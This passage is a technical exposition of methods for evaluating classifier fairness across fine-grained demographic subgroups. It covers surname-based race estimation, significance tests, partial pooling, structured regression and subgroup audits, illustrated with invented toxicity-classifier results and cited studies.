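Some organisations have no race labels and estimate them. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), which covers methods for measuring disparities when group labels are unreliable, cites reports on filling in missing race and ethnicity for people who enrolled in health insurance through HealthCare.gov. It also cites research on estimating race from surnames and first names. A common approach combines a person's surname with the area where they live:

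P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula assumes that, within a group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in a given area.

Detailed categories make the estimates much less reliable, because related groups often share names. Yang, for example, is a Chinese, Korean and Hmong surname. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers called Yang, of whom 45 are Hmong, 35 are Chinese, 15 are Korean and 5 are not Asian. The insurer makes 5 mistakes if it labels them all "Asian", but 55 if it labels them all "Hmong", the most likely detailed label.

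Now suppose that the insurer's model wrongly rejects 30% of claims from the Hmong customers and 10% from everyone else, with one claim per customer. The expected number of wrong rejections is

45 × 0.30 + 55 × 0.10 = 19

The insurer would report a rate of 19% for Hmong customers, although their true rate is 30%. The true rate for the 95 Asian customers is 19.5%, so 19% would have been almost correct under the label "Asian". The detailed label adds no information here and makes the broad group's rate look like the rate for Hmong customers.

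Using probabilities instead of a single best guess doesn't solve the problem. If the insurer counts each customer as 45% Hmong, 35% Chinese and 15% Korean, all three groups get a rate of 19%, and the measured disparity between them disappears. Names that belong almost entirely to one group would help, but people with those names may differ from the rest of the group. Asking a sample of customers how they identify, and using their answers to measure each group's rate, is more reliable.

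A name-based label is more useful when the name itself may cause the unfair treatment. An employer who screens out applicants called Yang reacts to the surname, whatever the applicant's ethnicity. Hanna and colleagues include surnames among the cues that shape how others see a person's race, and link them to discrimination in work and housing. To test a hiring model for this kind of bias, an evaluator could group applicants by surname without guessing their ethnicity.

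## Choosing the level of detail and reporting it

An evaluator can score the same predictions for every label and every broad group with almost no extra work. It is harder to choose which results to base a decision on and which to publish. The steps below guard against choosing a grouping because its results look good.

1. **State the harm and who bears it.** "The site removes harmless comments about Muslims, which silences the people who wrote them" calls for a false positive rate and a Muslim group. The evaluator should also name the comparison group and say how large a gap would matter.
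2. **Keep the original labels.** Storing the raters' fractions beside the merged groups lets anyone regroup the data later.
3. **Fix the mapping before seeing results.** A search made afterwards will always find an unfair group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, someone could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Later changes are acceptable if the report marks them as exploratory.
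4. **Compute every level the data allow,** with counts and intervals.
5. **Test whether the subgroups inside each broad group differ by more than noise.**
6. **Merge only for a stated reason.** The question may concern a whole topic, the subgroups may have similar rates, or small counts may identify people. If the reason is that a subgroup is too small, its own rate remains unknown after the merge.

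These steps apply to evaluation, and a developer may still train on different groups.

### Which level suits which decision

| Situation | Case for broad groups | Case for detailed groups | Case for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening many models | Few numbers, with little noise | Catches a model that fails one subgroup | Adds the subgroups most at risk without adding much noise |
| Deciding on deployment | Shows how widespread a problem is | Shows who would bear the errors | Gives small subgroups an estimate too |
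| Investigating a complaint | Shows whether the whole category has the problem | Matches the complaint | Helps to locate the cause |

For screening, it usually works best to compare models on three broad groups plus two or three large subgroups with a known history of errors. Fourteen models and 24 labels give 336 false positive rates, and the model with the best-looking set will have done well partly by chance. Using fewer groups reduces the influence of chance on the choice. Because all the models are tested on the same comments, an unusual sample affects them in similar ways, so a comparison between models is steadier than each model's own rate. An evaluator can keep several finalists and examine those in full detail.

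Deployment decisions should rely most on detailed results, because a broad group can pass while one of its subgroups fails. Each subgroup should get one of three results: within the limit, over it, or too little data to tell. A simple pass or fail doesn't work because the result can depend on how the data is split. When Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS reoffending data at random 20 times and checked each group against a fixed limit of 10 points, one small group's measured gap exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits. Their significance test gave the same answer every time, although a test can also be consistent because the group is too small for it to detect anything.

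When an evaluation responds to a complaint, the complaint determines the level of detail. If a mosque complains that a site removes its event notices, the evaluator needs comments about Muslims, and preferably about mosques. The rate for the whole religion category would mostly reflect comments about Christians. That rate becomes useful later, to diagnose the problem, because a fault that affects churches as well as mosques probably has a different cause from one that affects only mosques.

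*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* recommends supplementing subgroup results with controlled comparisons, choosing the controls based on knowledge of how the data arose. In the mosque's case, the evaluator could compare event notices of similar length from mosques and churches. Controlling for Arabic words would be a mistake, because errors triggered by those words may be the problem in the complaint.

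### Testing whether subgroups differ

Suppose an invented classifier produces these results on harmless comments that each mention one religion.

| Religion mentioned | Harmless comments | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 1,200 | 96 | 8.0% |
| Muslim | 500 | 90 | 18.0% |
| Jewish | 260 | 31 | 11.9% |
| Hindu | 40 | 10 | 25.0% |
| **All four** | **2,000** | **227** | **11.35%** |

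A chi-squared test checks whether one shared rate could explain all four results. With nₛ comments and rate pₛ in each subgroup, and a pooled rate P,

X² = Σ nₛ (pₛ − P)² / ( P(1 − P) )

Here X² is 42.9. If the four true rates were equal, X² would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the subgroups' rates clearly differ. When some subgroups are very small, the evaluator can instead shuffle the religion labels among the comments thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data give an X² at least as large as the original.

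The result depends heavily on the amount of data. With a tenth as many comments and the same four rates, X² would be 4.3, and the test would miss the difference. Failing to find a difference is therefore not a reason to merge.

A better reason to merge two groups is a confidence interval that rules out any difference large enough to matter. The Jewish and Christian rates differ by 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 8.2. This difference is not statistically significant, but it could be as large as 8 points, so these data don't justify a merge. The Black and White rates in the earlier *WILDS* example differ by 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.1. An evaluator who had decided in advance that 5 points was the smallest difference that mattered could merge those two groups.

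Both calculations treat comments as independent, which can be misleading. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) examines speech recognition errors on 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. Treating every clip as independent suggested that race and gender had a combined effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. Averaging each speaker's clips first removed the evidence for that effect. The same caution applies to comments that share an author or a news story.

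### Partial pooling

Partial pooling gives each subgroup an estimate between its own rate and a shared centre, such as the broad group's rate. It rests on two assumptions: the true subgroup rates scatter around the centre with variance τ², and each measured rate scatters around its true rate with sampling variance σₛ². The estimate is

estimate = centre + [ τ² / (τ² + σₛ²) ] × (measured rate − centre)

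The fraction in brackets is the weight on the subgroup's own data. It is close to 1 for a large subgroup and falls towards 0 as the subgroup gets smaller. If the subgroups barely differ, τ² is small and all the estimates move close to the centre.

To estimate τ², Herlihy and colleagues use a size-weighted version of the variance correction described earlier:

τ² = [ Σ nₛ (pₛ − P)² − (K − 1)v ] / ( N − Σ nₛ²/N )

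K is the number of subgroups, N is the total number of comments, and v is the average of pₛ(1 − pₛ), weighted by subgroup size. For the four religions, v is 0.0985 and

τ² = (4.312 − 0.295) / 1,120 = 0.0036

The true rates therefore typically lie about 6 points from the centre. The sampling variance for the 40 Hindu comments is 0.0985 / 40 = 0.0025, so the weight on their own rate is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0025) = 0.59. With the pooled rate as the centre,

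estimate = 11.35% + 0.59 × (25% − 11.35%) = 19.4%

The other three estimates move by less than half a point, because those subgroups have far more comments.

The estimate also depends on the choice of centre. The pooled rate mostly reflects comments about Christians. Herlihy and colleagues use an average that gives small subgroups more influence, which would put the centre at 14.8% and the Hindu estimate at 20.8%. Four subgroups are too few to estimate τ² well, so 19.4% is less precise than it looks.

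Partial pooling performs well when there are many subgroups. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested a version of it on four language models and a range of question-answering datasets, each divided into between 40 and more than 200 subgroups. They repeatedly drew small samples and compared the resulting estimates with results on the full data. Partial pooling reduced the average squared error by about 30% compared with estimating each subgroup's rate separately. It did worse than separate estimates on one set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

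Medical statisticians face the same problem when they estimate a treatment's effect in different kinds of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers trials with roughly 10 to 30 subgroups chosen in advance. It distinguishes one-way models, which pool the categories of a single variable such as age, from global models, which fit all the variables together. For toxicity data, a one-way model would pool religions only with one another. A global model would suit comments that mention both a religion and a gender.

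Partial pooling fails when a small subgroup really does differ from the others. Suppose the classifier flags 4 of 10 harmless comments about Sikhs, and the true rate is 40%. With the same τ² and centre as before, the weight on those comments is 0.27 and the estimate is 19%. Pooling has removed nearly three-quarters of the real difference between this subgroup and the centre. This shrinkage is strongest for the smallest subgroups.

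Fogliato and colleagues' intervals have a related weakness. They were about 20% narrower than ordinary ones, but they guarantee 95% coverage only on average across all subgroups, so they can hold for typical subgroups and repeatedly miss the true value for an exceptional one. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that a method designed to minimise average error may not suit someone interested in only a few subgroups. A complaint investigator is in that position and should start from the subgroup's own rate. In other cases, publishing the raw rate beside the pooled estimate lets readers see how much pooling changed it.

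*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) searches health data for groups of people who would benefit from an intervention. It gives the opposite warning, that separate estimates can exaggerate the differences between small groups, so it pools its estimates before selecting any group. Pooling suits a team that has to choose a few priorities from a long list, because the most extreme raw rates are often extreme partly by chance.

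### Structured regression

Structured regression also borrows information from other groups, but it uses what the groups have in common. Herlihy and colleagues predict each group's rate from a set of features:

predicted rate of group a = θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Each φ is a feature of the group and each θ is a number that the method learns. In the main test, the groups were the 32 combinations of four racial categories, four age bands and two genders among hospital patients with diabetes. The features included an indicator for each race, age band and gender, an indicator for each of the 32 combinations, and seven others, such as the average number of earlier hospital visits.

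The method chooses the θ values to minimise

Σ (predicted rate − measured rate)² / σₐ² + λ Σ |θⱼ|

Dividing by the sampling variance σₐ² gives reliable rates more influence. The second term, a lasso penalty, pushes the θ values towards zero unless the data strongly support them. The method reproduces the separate rates when λ is zero and gives every group the same rate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by testing how well the method predicts data held out from the fit at different values of λ.

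One study used almost 74,000 hospital admissions to calculate the true values and drew test sets of 5,000. Even at that size, a test set had only six Hispanic women aged 80 or over, and nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 people. Structured regression and partial pooling were much more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. The intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

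The same framework can test explanations for gaps between groups. The evaluator fits one model with a few features and another with more, then checks whether the extra features improve the fit by more than chance would. In the diabetes data, adding race, age and gender to a model that already included the clinical features improved the fit for the false positive rate, so those clinical features alone did not account for the gaps. The false negative rate showed no detectable variation, but its intervals were very wide. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the sample was too small to tell whether the rate varied, and they don't treat the result as evidence of equal performance.

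For toxicity data, the features could include an indicator for each religion, the average comment length and the share of comments that quote someone else. The method would work poorly if a classifier had learned one false association, such as treating the word "Sikh" as an insult. None of the shared features would explain those errors, and if few comments mentioned Sikhs, the penalty might shrink the coefficient for the Sikh indicator to zero. In the speech data, structured regression also pulled the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates (Black men and White women) towards the average. Herlihy and colleagues tested the method in only two domains, and they advise against interpreting the individual θ values, which varied too much to be reliable.

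### Finding or writing more examples

Statistical methods can't replace missing data. When a dataset lacks the demographic labels that matter, Wang and colleagues suggest collecting more, with care for privacy. An evaluator may also need to collect more examples. Reducing the standard error of the Hindu false positive rate to 2 points would require about 470 harmless comments in that group, 430 more than the invented test set has.

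Finding more comments by random sampling would be very slow. If the test set contains about 24,500 comments and 40 of them are harmless comments about Hindus, raters would have to read about 260,000 more to find another 430. Searching for words such as "Hindu" or "Diwali" is much faster but mostly finds explicit references, which a classifier may treat differently from indirect ones. Adding comments from news stories about relevant subjects, whether or not they contain a search term, would reduce this bias.

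Extra comments also change the subgroup weights in the pooled rate. If the classifier flagged 25% of the 430 new comments, the rate for religion would rise by more than two percentage points. The evaluator should mark the added comments and either leave them out of the pooled rate or weight them so that the subgroup keeps its original share.

If a model assigns the identity labels to the new comments, its mistakes can bias the rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* describes a way to report this. The evaluator assumes a plausible range of labelling error, separately for flagged and unflagged examples, and recalculates the group's rate across that range. If the conclusion changes within the range, people need to check the labels.

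For very rare identities, an evaluator can write templates like those in Borkan and colleagues' tests of Perspective, such as "My ___ neighbour fixed our fence". Templates take little effort to write and are useful for investigating a complaint about a particular term. They don't measure how often the classifier makes mistakes on real comments, which are longer and include sarcasm, quotations and arguments between groups. The evaluator should therefore report templated results in their own table and never add them to the counts of a small subgroup.

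Text written by a language model sounds more natural, but it may repeat the stereotypes that the test is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues raise a related objection to generating images of faces from underrepresented groups, which they say can resemble blackface. They leave open whether this is acceptable if only a machine sees the results. For text, asking people from the community to write or check the examples would reduce both problems.

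### Auditing many overlapping subgroups

All the methods so far need a list of subgroups. Kearns and colleagues instead search a huge number of subgroups for the worst disparity. This guards against the "fairness gerrymandering" described earlier, where results look fair for each broad attribute but not for their combinations. Checking each combination separately soon becomes impractical, because 24 yes-or-no identity labels produce almost 17 million combinations (2²⁴).

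Kearns and colleagues turn the search for subgroups with unusual error rates into a prediction problem. To audit false positives, the evaluator takes the harmless comments and trains a second model to predict, from the identity labels alone, which of them the classifier flagged. If the second model beats guessing, the comments it predicts were flagged form a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve every case. Ordinary learning methods can still work well on real data.

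Their standard is

(share of all examples that are harmless and in the group) × |FPR of the group − overall FPR| ≤ γ

for every subgroup in the search, where γ is a limit that the evaluator chooses. They also train classifiers to meet it. On data about 1,994 US communities, they predicted which had high rates of violent crime and defined subgroups by 18 attributes, mostly about race. Their classifiers ranged from 12% error with a weighted gap of 0.025 to 21% error with no gap. A follow-up on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), found that requiring fairness only on the broad attributes left substantial unfairness in subgroups.

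Multiplying by the group's share limits the influence of noisy rates from tiny groups and lets Kearns and colleagues prove that results on a large enough sample will hold for the population. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this weighting understates harm to minorities. In their example, a system gives a good outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the two groups are equally large, the minority's weighted gap is 0.175. If the minority is 1% of the population, the weighted gap falls to 0.007, although its members are treated just as badly.

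The weighting doesn't necessarily favour most people either. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) considers 991 groups, one with 1% of the population and 990 with 0.1% each. The largest group tends to determine the result, even though the other groups together make up 99% of the population.

Foulds and colleagues propose a limit on the ratio between any two groups' outcome rates, whatever the groups' sizes. A limit that holds for the detailed groups also holds for the broad groups made from them. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) points out that the measure depends only on the best and worst groups, so an improvement for a group in between doesn't change it. The measure also brings back the noise that the weighting was meant to control. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that Foulds and colleagues smooth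 the rates of small groups for this reason.

Changing the limit on the weighted gap doesn't solve the problem. When Ferrara and colleagues compared it with their significance test on COMPAS and Adult, no single limit separated the statistically supported gaps from the rest. For identity labels, this kind of audit is most useful for finding combinations that nobody thought to list. The evaluator should search one half of the test data, then measure the unweighted gaps for the flagged groups in the other half. A search through millions of groups will always find some gaps that are due to chance, and these usually won't reappear in the second half. The search will also miss very rare combinations, so it can't replace a list of small communities that need separate attention.

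### A table to copy

The next table gives the full results for the invented classifier. Unlike the earlier table, it includes comments that mention two religions. Brackets contain 95% Wilson intervals.

| Comments that mention | Harmless | False positive rate | Toxic | True positive rate | Also mention another listed religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Religion, pooled** | 2,100 | 11.4% (10.1–12.9) | 380 | 72.1% (67.4–76.4) | 118, counted once |
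| Christians | 1,300 | 8.4% (7.0–10.0) | 150 | 72.0% (64.3–78.6) | 118 |
| Muslims | 560 | 17.7% (14.7–21.1) | 180 | 73.9% (67.0–79.8) | 72 |
| Jews | 300 | 11.7% (8.5–15.8) | 60 | 68.3% (55.8–78.7) | 46 |
| Hindus | 40 | 25.0% (14.2–40.2) | 8 | 62.5% (30.6–86.3) | 0 |
| *Excluded: atheists only* | 80 | 8.8% (4.3–17.0) | 10 | 70.0% (39.7–89.2) | 0 |
| **Comparison: all other comments** | 20,000 | 5.0% (4.7–5.3) | 2,000 | 70.0% (68.0–72.0) | 0 |

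A few notes should accompany it:

- **Question:** does the classifier wrongly flag harmless comments about religious communities? The writers of those comments bear the harm.
- **Mapping:** fixed before testing. Religion combines Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu. Atheist is excluded because the question concerns religious communities, and those comments stay in the comparison group.
- **Membership:** at least half of the raters chose the label, and a comment joins the religion group if it carries any of the four labels.
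- **Difference between subgroups:** X² = 42.9 for false positives, using comments that mention one religion.
- **Partial pooling:** the estimate for Hindus is 19.4%, with the pooled rate as the centre.
- **Uncertainty not covered:** the intervals assume independent comments and describe one training run.

The equalized-odds gap is 6.4 points for religion as a whole and 12.7 points for Muslims, so the broad figure understates the gap for the second-largest subgroup by about half. The Hindu rate may be even worse than the Muslim rate, but ranking them requires more data, because eight toxic comments are too few to show much about how well the classifier catches abuse of Hindus.

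Ferrara and colleagues warn that an auditor can hide bias by choosing the most favourable fairness measure, and they ask for results on every measure tested. Evaluators should likewise report results for every mapping they tried, which may require several tables.

Some signs that a published grouping may be concealing a disparity are easy to check:

- The paper names its broad groups but doesn't list the labels in them.
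- The subgroup counts add up to much less than the pooled count, so some labels have no result of their own.
- An "other" group has an error rate but no list of contents.
- The only result is a gap or a summary of gaps, without the underlying rates and group sizes.
- The authors fitted a correction to broad groups and checked it only on those groups.
- The mapping differs from the authors' earlier work on the same data, with no explanation.
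- The paper treats "no significant difference" as proof of equal treatment and gives no intervals.
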